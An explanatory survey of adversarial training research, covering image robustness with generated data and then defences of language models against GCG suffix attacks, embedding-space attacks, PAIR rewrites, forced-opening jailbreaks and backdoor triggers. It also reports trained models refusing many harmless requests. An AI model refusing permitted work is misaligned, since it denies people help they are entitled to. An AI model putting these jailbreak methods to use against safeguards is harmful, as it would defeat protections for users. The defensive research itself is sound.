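Generated images have contributed more to recent CIFAR-10 scores than any change to the attack. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) showed how generators trained only on the original training set could enlarge it and improve robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a ViT-B on different mixtures of real and generated images, for 1,000 epochs each time to keep the amount of training equal. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% with only real images, 73.77% with 90% generated images, and 73.56% with only generated images.

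Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that part of this gain is an artefact. A generator that produces tens of millions of images will produce some near-copies of test images, so a model trained on them has effectively been trained on part of the test. Measuring similarity by internal features, they found that the generated datasets were closer to the test set than the original training images were. Robustness also improved most on the test images with the closest generated counterparts. Training on roughly the 1% of generated images most similar to the test set could give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

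The last result shows that nearby images account for much of the benefit, but not that the published scores are too high. Pan, Tang and colleagues had to use the test set to find the most similar 1%, which ordinary training does not do. A generator trained only on the training images has no information specific to the test images, so it should produce equally close matches for new photographs from the same source. A much larger collection of real photographs should do the same. On this view, extra data helps by covering the space around unseen images, and the score is a fair estimate of robustness on images of that kind.

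The criticism is stronger if the scores are meant to predict robustness on other kinds of images, where the generated data would offer fewer close matches. It would also apply if the original training set contained near-copies of test images, which a generator could then multiply. Testing the same models on newly collected photographs from the same source would help settle the matter. If generated data helped as much on these as on the old test set, similarity would not have inflated the scores.

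Huang and colleagues question another part of the usual explanation, suggesting that the realism of the generated images may not be the main factor. They point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. In their measurements, a WideResNet trained with generated data needed 11 directions in its internal feature space to keep 99% of its accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 14 for one trained without it. This is consistent with generated data teaching simpler features, but the difference is small. Image quality still matters, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that better images lowered the loss at every level of compute.

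## Training language models on token attacks found by search

Searching for adversarial examples takes much more computation with language models than with image models. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can't change a token slightly, the way they can brighten a pixel, so small gradient steps like PGD's don't work directly on text.

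In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), Howe, Zajac and colleagues studied adversarial training on such attacks. They revised the study in 2025 with a new training procedure and larger models. They turned two families of open language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 7 billion), into binary classifiers. The tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive (IMDB), choosing the more harmless of two conversations (Harmless), checking whether two passwords matched (PasswordMatch) and comparing the lengths of two words (WordLength).

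Their main attack adds ten tokens to the end of the text and succeeds if the model's answer changes from correct to wrong. The added tokens must not change what the correct answer is. Some of the artificial tasks guarantee this, and for the others the researchers checked a random sample by hand.

### Why searching over tokens is expensive

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token suffixes. Gradients help only a little in searching them. A model converts each token into a vector of numbers, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if that vector moved slightly. Replacing a token moves the vector a long way, so the gradient doesn't reliably predict the new loss. FGSM has a similar problem when the loss is curved.

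Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements. In Howe and colleagues' version, each iteration finds the 256 most promising replacements for each of ten token positions. It then tries 128 of these 2,560 swaps and keeps the one that pushes the model furthest towards the wrong answer.

Trying the candidate token swaps takes nearly all the computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count 128 forward passes for the candidates and the equivalent of three more for the gradient. One iteration takes about 131 forward passes, compared with two or three for a PGD step. A search of 64 iterations takes about 8,400, while a weight update on the same text takes three. The true gap is smaller for suffix attacks, because the model can store its calculations on the unchanged text before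 the suffix and reuse them.

GCG also needs more computation to attack larger models. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much it needed, on average, to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. It took 20 trillion operations for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, 174 trillion for one with 3 billion and 400 trillion for one with 7 billion. The largest model has 14 times as many weights as the smallest, so most of the 20-fold increase probably comes from the extra computation needed to run it. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* recounts how such heavy computation led researchers to attack the vectors directly.

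### A growing pool of attacked examples

Because new attacks are so expensive, Howe and colleagues keep the old ones. They start with a classifier that they have already trained on ordinary text and an empty pool of attacked examples. Each round of the 2025 procedure then has four steps:

1. Attack 200 random training texts, using the current model.
2. Add the results to the pool.
3. Build a training set of 1,000 examples. Up to 800 come from the pool, and the rest come from 20,000 unaltered texts.
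4. Train the model on this set and save a checkpoint.

The training set contains 200 attacked examples in the first round, 400 in the second, 600 in the third and 800 from the fourth onwards. Each round creates 200 new attacked examples, so a run of eight rounds creates 1,600 and trains on attacked examples 5,200 times, using each one 3.25 times on average. A run of 60 rounds uses each one 3.9 times on average. Running new attacks on 800 texts in every round would take four times as much computation as attacking 200.

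Even with this reuse, the search takes up almost all the computation. With 36 iterations per attack, 200 attacks take about 943,000 forward passes, while training on 1,000 examples takes the equivalent of 3,000. These figures assume texts of equal length, searches that run all 36 iterations, and no stored calculations. Reducing the total substantially requires attacking fewer texts or searching for less time, since reducing the computation for the weight update would barely change it.

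The pool also exposes the model to old attacks again. Cai and colleagues' image networks lost their robustness to early attacks until batch mixing brought those attacks back. However, an attack from an early round may no longer fool the current model, so once the pool holds more than 800 examples, the sampling favours recent attacks and those with a high loss. The procedure ranks the attacks by loss and by recency, averages the two ranks into a single rank ρ, and draws each attack with a weight of

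exp(0.005ρ)

An attack about 140 places lower in the combined ranking has half the weight.

Suppose the pool holds 2,000 attacks after ten rounds. An attack that is the newest but has the lowest loss has a combined rank of about 1,000, as does one that is the oldest but has the highest loss, so the two are equally likely to enter the training set. An attack that is both the newest and the highest in loss has a combined rank of 2,000 and about 148 times the weight of either. If two attacks have similar losses but come from consecutive rounds, their recency ranks differ by about 200 and their combined ranks by about 100, so the newer one has about 1.65 times the weight.

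### Lengthening the search each round

The number of GCG iterations, k, rises during training according to

k = k_start + (r/R)(k_end − k_start)

where r is the current round and R is the total number of rounds. For GCG, k rises from 8 to 64. With R = 8, the fourth round uses 8 + (4/8) × 56 = 36 iterations.

Howe and colleagues explain that if the attack's strength stays fixed, the model becomes so robust to it in later rounds that the attack hardly ever succeeds. Image researchers had the same problem with PGD. Howe and colleagues therefore schedule the attack's strength in advance, whereas strength-adaptive training for images adjusts the attack until the loss reaches a target.

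The ramp also differs from most of the image methods, which widened the perturbation budget, because it lengthens only the search and lets the attacker add ten tokens throughout. It is therefore meant to improve example quality within a fixed set of permitted changes, which the image experiments on steady difficulty largely did not test.

Howe and colleagues don't compare the ramp with a fixed attack, so we can't tell from their results how much the ramp helps. A run of eight rounds averages 39.5 iterations per attack, so a control with 39 or 40 iterations in every round would use about the same amount of computation. If the ramp did better than this control, the reason would have to be the order of weak and strong attacks.

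The first version of the study used a fixed attack of ten iterations for up to 30 rounds. Training on this weak attack still improved robustness, and part of the gain carried over to an attack of 30 iterations, which defeated undefended models nearly every time. That version also used smaller models and a training set that grew every round, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the ramp.

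### Robustness after a few rounds

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. The test attack was GCG with 128 iterations, twice as many as the longest search in training. With more rounds, the success rate fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers usually lose accuracy on unaltered images when they become more robust.

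Adversarial training that used only 0.001% as much compute as pretraining (the original training on general text) made Pythia models much less vulnerable to attack on the spam task. An attack that used 0.0001% as much compute as pretraining succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after it.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given robustness. They still needed more computation overall, because each round took more. In the first version, for example, eight rounds of training on a model with 17.6 million weights gave better robustness than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, and used slightly less computation.

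Without adversarial training, larger models tended to be harder to attack, but not reliably. The random seed and the choice of pretraining checkpoint mattered about as much as a tenfold change in size. Large models that began with an advantage kept it during adversarial training but didn't extend it.

Attackers can also use more compute. For a model of a given size, doubling the compute for adversarial training meant that an attacker needed more compute to maintain a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that attack would eventually require more compute than defence if the trend continued, but this extrapolates well beyond the models they tested.

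### Other attacks and other positions

BEAST is a faster attack that builds a suffix token by token, keeping the most promising candidates at each stage. Howe and colleagues used a weakened version, which added 25 tokens and drew candidate tokens from a small separate model. GCG training made models of every size more robust to BEAST, roughly in proportion to their robustness to GCG. The result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding because BEAST was the weaker of the two attacks.

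Moving the added tokens was harder for the models to handle. In one test, GCG inserted them 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. Large models kept most of their robustness on the spam task, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, handled the new position on the spam task but not on the harder Harmless task.

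No model was reliably robust when the attack put its tokens at the beginning of the input. Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one seed because it took much more compute. Changing a token at the beginning affects the model's calculations on everything after it, so little of the stored computation can be reused.

This failure limits what a better search can achieve. The added tokens were always at the end during training, so even finding the worst possible suffix would not teach the model to handle a prefix. Training on attacks in several positions might, but each extra position would add to a search that already takes a lot of compute.

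The tests also use attacks that don't adapt to the defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks designed around 12 recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although those defences had almost never failed in their original evaluations. A longer GCG search can't rule out similar failures here.

### Training on random tokens

Howe and colleagues also trained models on a much cruder attack, RandomToken. It replaces all ten tokens with random ones, checks the model's answer, and repeats until the answer is wrong or the attempts run out. The limit on attempts rose from 1,024 to 2,048 during training, and the smallest models trained for 250 rounds instead of 60.

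A RandomToken attempt needs only one forward pass, so 1,024 attempts use about as much compute as eight GCG iterations, the length of GCG's search at the start of training. By the end of training, 2,048 attempts use about a quarter as much compute as 64 GCG iterations. RandomToken also stops as soon as it succeeds, which lowers its average compute further.

The resulting models were much less robust to GCG. For small models, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learn something simple and useful from seeing any strange suffix, while larger models have already learned it and need more sophisticated attacks to improve. Similarly, in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, training on random noise barely reduced the error on adversarial examples.

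The first version of the study reached the opposite conclusion about size. In that version, RandomToken training made models with more than 100 million weights much more robust to GCG, and the attack's success rate was below 25% after four rounds of training. For smaller models, the rate was still near 70% or higher after ten rounds. The first version tested the models with only ten GCG iterations, while the later version used 128. The stronger attack may have exposed weaknesses in the larger models that ten iterations did not, although the training procedure had also changed.

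### How defence compute grows with model size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the data that Howe and colleagues released. Canale preregistered the method and decision rules, publishing them before examining any outcomes. This guards against choosing whichever analysis gives the most attractive result.

Canale measured how much compute each Pythia model needed, counting both the search and the weight updates, before GCG's success rate fell to 10% or less. The test attack used 128 iterations. To meet the target, the rate had to stay at or below 10% at the next tested checkpoint, and accuracy on unaltered text had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value. The main analysis covered the spam task, with eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights and two runs per size. All 16 runs met the target.

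The compute required grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights (the 95% interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78). Ten times as many weights required about four times as much defence compute. Pretraining compute grew tenfold for the same increase, because every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text. Defence compute therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

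The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42. The largest model has about 340 times as many weights as the smallest, so by this fit it needed about a twelfth as many examples. If the compute per example is proportional to N, total compute should grow as N^(1 − 0.42), or N^0.58, which is close to the measured result.

The other tasks gave smaller exponents, though with wide intervals:

| Task | Exponent for defence compute | 95% interval |
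|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |

The conclusion was the same with other targets and test attacks. On the spam task, the exponent was 0.58 for a target of 5% and 0.47 for a target of 20%. Testing with 32 or 64 iterations instead of 128 gave 0.50. Leaving out one model size at a time gave values from 0.55 to 0.66. The exponent may rise with model size (p = 0.06), so using 0.60 to predict the compute needed for much larger models could underestimate it.

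Canale could not estimate an exponent for RandomToken training because none of those models reached the target on any of the four tasks. Their lowest GCG success rates were 15–35%. Within the range tested, more rounds of training could not make up for poor adversarial examples.

### The ramp depends on the size of the model

The exponent of 0.60 doesn't describe the effect of size alone, because Howe and colleagues changed the training schedule with size. To spend similar amounts of compute on each model, they used eight rounds for models with about a billion weights, up to 60 for smaller ones and as few as five for larger ones. Since the ramp always runs from 8 to 64 iterations, it rises much faster in a short run:

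| Round | 5-round run (largest models) | 8-round run (about 1 billion weights) | 60-round run (smallest models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 36.0 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 64.0 | 43.0 | 12.7 |
| 8 | – | 64.0 | 15.5 |
| 60 | – | – | 64.0 |

*GCG iterations per attack, calculated from the ramp formula before rounding.*

After four rounds, the largest models have trained on attacks from searches of up to 53 iterations, and the smallest on attacks from searches of no more than 12. If models learn more per example from stronger attacks, large models would need fewer rounds even if size made no difference. But stronger attacks can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also needed fewer examples in the first version of the study, which used the same ten-iteration attack and the same number of rounds for every size.

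The effect on compute is harder to predict. Canale argues that a slow ramp probably increases the compute needed to defend small models, which would make the measured exponent too low. But weak attacks take less compute. The first five rounds take 208 iterations in total per attacked text in a five-round run and 54 in a 60-round run. If short searches are good enough early on, as weak attacks were in AdvXL's pretraining on images, a slow ramp would save compute on small models and make the exponent too high instead.

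The four smallest models were trained with the same 60-round schedule, so comparing them avoids the problem. Their exponent was 0.25, but the 95% interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show the direction of the bias. Training every size with the same number of rounds and the same ramp would answer the question. However, five rounds might be too few for the smallest models, and 60 would take a lot of compute for the largest.

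## Training language models on attacks in embedding space

Searching over tokens takes nearly all the computation in GCG training, so some researchers skip that search. An embedding attack instead changes the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, and small gradient steps work on them much as they do on pixels. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used this attack to build a training method called continuous adversarial training (CAT). It teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests even under jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make them comply. For these models, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

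### A few gradient steps on the token vectors

Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a safe answer s, which is always the same short apology. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

δ* = argmax over δ of log p(h | x + δ), where no token's vector moves further than ε

Xhonneux and colleagues take ten signed gradient steps and set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token vector. The weight update then minimizes

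−log p(s | x + δ*) + log p(h | x + δ*) − log p(u | v)

Minimizing this loss makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under attack. The last term is the ordinary training loss on a normal request v and its answer u. It keeps the model useful, since a model that refused everything would do well on the other two terms.

Adversarial training for image models usually searches for examples with the highest loss, but this attack optimizes for one particular answer. An example can therefore be close to the worst case for that answer and still reveal little about other harmful answers the model might give.

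A variant called CAPO needs no data on normal requests. Its loss is (r − 1/(2β))², where r is the log-odds of the safe answer over the harmful one under attack, minus the original model's log-odds without an attack. With β = 0.25 the target is r = 2, which means the odds under attack should be e², or about 7.4, times the original odds. A finite target discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

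When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model without the attack, robustness did not improve, so the gains don't come from fine-tuning alone. Training with one attack step made the model about as robust as training with ten, but slightly less useful. One-step training also works well for image models when the perturbation budget is small.

### How much computation this saves

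Xhonneux and colleagues compare their methods with R2D2, a GCG-based training method from Mazeika and colleagues. R2D2 uses 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to attack one example, while the embedding attack uses 10 of each, or 128 times fewer passes in total. Over a whole training run, R2D2 uses 165.6 million passes, 299 times as many as CAPO's 552,960.

Most of that ratio comes from the length of the runs. R2D2 makes 2,000 updates on batches of 256, and CAPO makes 360 on batches of 64, so R2D2 processes 22 times as many examples. It doesn't refresh every attack at every update, which brings its average down to about 324 passes per example, against 24 for CAPO. The cheaper attack therefore accounts for a factor of 13.5. (The listed total for CAT is only 234,000 passes, or fewer than five per example. That is possible only if most examples in a batch are normal requests that need no attack.)

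Later estimates of time and money also show smaller savings than the pass counts do. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method uses over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. One likely reason is that a GPU can test many of GCG's candidate tokens at the same time, while each embedding step has to wait for the one before it.

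### Vectors that match no token

After an embedding attack, the vectors generally don't correspond to any tokens. This can make the example stronger, because the attack can move every vector in any direction and follow the gradient closely, while a token attack has to jump between a limited number of points. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) describes embedding attacks as considerably more powerful than token attacks.

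It also makes the attack unrealistic for most deployed models, since people who use a model through a website or programming interface can send only text. The attack is realistic for models with public weights, because an attacker can run them and feed them any vectors.

A stronger attack isn't necessarily more general. A suffix attack adds new tokens, which small changes to the existing vectors can't reproduce. A model could resist every embedding perturbation within the budget and still fail against a suffix attack, so only tests can show whether the robustness carries over.

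Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between models' loss under embedding attacks and their loss under GCG. But a correlation of that size has that p-value only if it was calculated from four data points, and all the models were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO.

### Tests with a wider set of attacks

In the original tests, CAT made five models more robust on average to three attacks. One of these attacks, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite a request repeatedly, and it still often succeeded against two of the models. Against Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after training with CAT and 40% after training with R2D2.

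Dékány and colleagues tested the released versions of both models and found the reverse, with 42.5% after CAT and 7.5% after R2D2. PAIR's results depend heavily on the attacking model and its settings, and both studies used only 40 requests, so a ranking based on this attack alone is unreliable.

They therefore also counted a request as broken if at least one of their tests produced a harmful answer. The tests were the plain request, GCG and five kinds of rewritten or human-written prompt. By this measure, the released CAT model failed on 70% of requests, although GCG alone succeeded on only 5%. R2D2 failed on 77.5%, so its more compute-intensive token search didn't give broad protection either.

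### Adding perturbations to paraphrased requests

MixAT, by Dékány and colleagues, covers more of these attacks by changing where the embedding attack starts. In half of the batches, it replaces the harmful requests with persuasive paraphrases, then perturbs the paraphrases' token vectors. In the other half, it perturbs the plain requests, as CAT does. A larger variant also includes GCG suffixes in 10% of the training mix.

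The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, then the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of 250 requests designed to detect excessive refusal.

| Model | Undefended | CAT, retrained | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 / 98.8 | 67.5 / 50.0 | 15.0 / 74.0 | 7.5 / 56.4 |
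| Llama-3-8B | 90.0 / 98.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 25.0 / 40.0 | 15.0 / 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 / 99.2 | 92.5 / 52.4 | 15.0 / 40.4 | 5.0 / 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 / 98.8 | 82.5 / 42.0 | 7.5 / 47.2 | – |

MixAT, which applies paraphrases and embedding attacks to the same request, is far more robust than CAT. On Llama-3-8B, it left 25% of requests vulnerable, compared with 37.5% when training used the two in separate batches and 70% when it used paraphrases alone.

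MixAT also needed less compute than CAT. Training Zephyr-7B cost about $11 with MixAT and $20 with CAT, because MixAT ran for 300 updates instead of 760, although each update took about 50% longer. Adding the GCG suffixes raised training time nearly eightfold.

The attacks have to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks in advance on the original Llama-3-8B, the share of vulnerable requests rose from 25% to 52.5%. Image researchers found a similar loss of quality when they reused old perturbations for too long.

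The more serious problem is over-refusal. Three of the four MixAT models refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest requests, and CAT does about as badly. Multiple-choice tests hardly show this. On Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 77.7% to 75.6%, but lowered its score for conversation quality from 85.3 to 62.3 out of 100.

Xhonneux and colleagues had already explained part of this discrepancy. The usual multiple-choice tests leave out the formatting that marks a conversation, and a model may refuse much more often when that formatting is present. They also noticed that trained models had partly learned the style of the training requests. The models refused harmless commands in that style but answered requests phrased differently, including harmful ones.

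### Perturbing the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation from the token vectors to activations deeper in the network. Sheshadri and colleagues reason that these activations represent more abstract concepts, so training against changes to them may remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly. Their attack uses projected gradient descent to find perturbations at four evenly spaced layers that make the harmful answer more likely, with a separate budget for each layer. It perturbs only the request's token positions.

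They combined LAT with embedding attacks on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives the Llama-3-8B results in percent. Plain refusal training uses the same kinds of answers but no attack. In a forced-opening attack, the attacker makes the model's reply begin with a few compliant words.

| Measure | Undefended | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
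| GCG success | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Forced-opening success | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

Training with LAT and embedding attacks took nine times as many passes as plain refusal training. On Llama-2-7B, embedding attacks alone took as many passes as the two combined, so adding LAT required almost no extra computation.

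Perturbing activations also helps when nobody knows which input triggers the bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five backdoored models, which behave harmfully when given a secret phrase, and used a separate model to rate the safety of the replies. With the phrase present, one backdoored model's score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with ordinary preference training, and to 2.7 when they added LAT.

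But LAT is hard to tune. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the choices of data, layers and budget all had a large influence. Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce the released Llama-3-8B model with the public code. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the released model and on 67.5% against their own version. On Zephyr-7B, one version of LAT answered 93.2% of the XSTest requests but was vulnerable on 97.5% of harmful requests. Another version lowered the vulnerability to 52.5%, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

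### Short suffixes in training, long ones in testing

Another way to save computation is to keep the token search but limit it to shorter suffixes. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on short suffixes protects against much longer ones, and that the length needed in training grows only as the square root of the length of the attacker's suffix.

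Their proof concerns a much simpler model, a transformer with one linear attention layer. Its prompt lists N examples of a linear relationship, and the model has to predict the value for a new point. The attacker adds M further examples and shifts each input by a limited distance. Instead of minimizing the worst-case loss itself, training minimizes an upper bound on it. The error under attack is then at most

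O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where d is the number of dimensions of each input, and M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and testing. Making the test suffix four times as long while doubling the training suffix leaves the last term unchanged. If training on 5 added examples were enough against 30, training on 10 would be enough against 120. The theorem doesn't give a sufficient length for any real model, because it leaves out the constants.

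Fu and colleagues then trained five language models of 7 to 8 billion weights on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and tested them on suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the attacks' success rate by at least 30% in every suffix test. GCG's success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test / M_train on all five models.

The experiments support the practical claim better than they support the square root, because many other formulas in which longer training suffixes help and longer test suffixes hurt would produce a similar correlation. Some other attacks showed no clear relationship, usually because their success rate was already near zero.

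Training on longer suffixes didn't improve protection against rewritten requests. On Vicuna-7B, training with 20-token suffixes reduced PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42%, while training with 50-token suffixes reduced it only to 55%. Training Vicuna also took less time with the shorter suffixes, 13.8 hours compared with 20.4.

### A theory of embedding attacks and a regularizer

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extend this theory to explain why embedding attacks protect against changes to the input itself. They add a trainable embedding matrix W to the linear transformer and perturb its output during training. The error under a suffix attack is then at most

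O((1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1)

Here ρ is the attacker's budget for each input, ε is the embedding budget in training, and σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches each direction. A larger ε lowers the bound, so training on attacks in embedding space helps against attacks in input space.

Part of this protection can come from the model responding less to its input. If W stays fixed while ε grows, the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero for every input. Such a model is very hard to attack but useless, like a chat model that refuses everything.

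The bound also suggests avoiding very large or very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty β · Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)² to CAT's loss, where σ̄ is the average singular value. The penalty is zero when all the singular values are equal, and 2β when they are 1, 2 and 3.

They tested six models with six attacks. The table gives GCG's success rate and a win rate, both in percent. The win rate is how often a judge model chose the trained model's answers over those of an older reference model, adjusted for answer length.

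| Model | GCG: undefended | CAT | Regularized | Win rate: undefended | CAT | Regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
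| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Compared with CAT, the regularized method leaves Vicuna and Mistral much more useful and makes Llama-2 and Qwen somewhat more robust. On Llama-3.1, it lowers the win rate by 16 points more than CAT does and improves robustness to GCG by one point. Every model loses usefulness under both methods, and Mistral loses most of it.

These results don't isolate the regularizer's effect, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in their method. That change alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna. Varying β between 0.2 and 1.0 had little consistent effect. A run with the lower weight and no regularizer would show how much the regularizer contributes.

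The run times support the claim that embedding attacks make adversarial training faster. CAT took about 16 minutes on Vicuna. GCG training with 20-token suffixes took Fu and colleagues 50 times as long, although the setups differed. The regularizer increased CAT's run time by 9% to 36%.

### Giving hard examples more weight

WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps the embedding attack and changes how training averages the losses. It trains for the worst reweighting of the examples that stays within a set distance of equal weights. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how much two distributions differ. The loss for a batch becomes

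λr + (λ + κ) · log(average of exp(Lᵢ/(λ + κ)))

where Lᵢ is the adversarial loss on example i, r is the permitted distance, κ is a small constant for stability and λ sets the strength of the reweighting. Each example effectively gets a weight proportional to exp(Lᵢ/(λ + κ)). For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight if λ + κ is 1, and 55% if it is 10. WARDEN either learns λ along with the model or solves for the best value at every update.

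Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to CAT, CAPO and MixAT on four models. The table shows some of their results in percent. Attack success is the average over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts automatically. The last two columns give the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and base method | Attack success, base | With WARDEN | Harmless answered, base | With WARDEN |
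|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO (λ solved) | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO (λ solved) | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT (λ learned) | 6.3 | 0.0 | 100 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT (λ solved) | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT (λ learned) | 3.1 | 1.3 | 90.0 | 100 |

The gains are largest where the base method left the model vulnerable, but two of the improved models answered far fewer harmless requests. Solving for λ avoided this on Llama-3-8B, which answered all 40 harmless requests, but it also removed most of the gain in robustness.

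WARDEN's tests also leave out the attacks that worked best against CAT. Dékány and colleagues found that the released CAT version of Zephyr-7B failed on at most 5% of requests under each of WARDEN's four test attacks, but on 40% or more under PAIR and two other rewriting attacks. Geometry-aware reweighting also looked strong on images until researchers tried different attacks, so WARDEN needs to be tested against other attacks too.

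### Requests and replies that training does not cover

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that embedding attacks search only near a fixed list of requests. Models trained on these attacks can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. A better search around the original requests wouldn't necessarily find such rewordings.

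Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), collects more varied starting points. It uses a diffusion language model, which can generate a request to fit a given answer, to write 1,000 candidate prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours. It keeps the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour and applies embedding attacks to them. These attacks are limited in their number of steps but not in how far they move the vectors. Image attacks need a distance limit because they could otherwise turn a horse into a dog, but here the researchers want the model to withhold the harmful answer whatever prompt leads to it. They report substantially better robustness than with CAT, LAT and MixAT.

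Even with better prompts, DAT leaves models vulnerable when their replies are forced to start with compliance. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) started a DAT-trained Qwen2.5-14B's replies with the first tokens of compliant answers. The model normally refused from the start, but after these openings it often kept complying or produced broken text.

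They trace this to the training objective, which evaluates the model only at points along fixed safe and harmful answers. They prove that two models can have the same training loss even if one always returns to a refusal after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that the model's behaviour at each point in a reply is independent of its behaviour at other points. Real networks use the same weights at every point, so some of the training may carry over to other replies, as the forced-opening results for LAT suggest.

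Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead train on replies that the model itself writes under attack. A frozen copy of the model sees the request without the attack, and training moves the attacked model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's at each token of the reply. The copy can also receive an instruction to refuse. The resulting models returned to a refusal more often than DAT's at every opening length tested, and attacks succeeded less often on both models in the comparison. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely fell, but the models still refused too many harmless requests.
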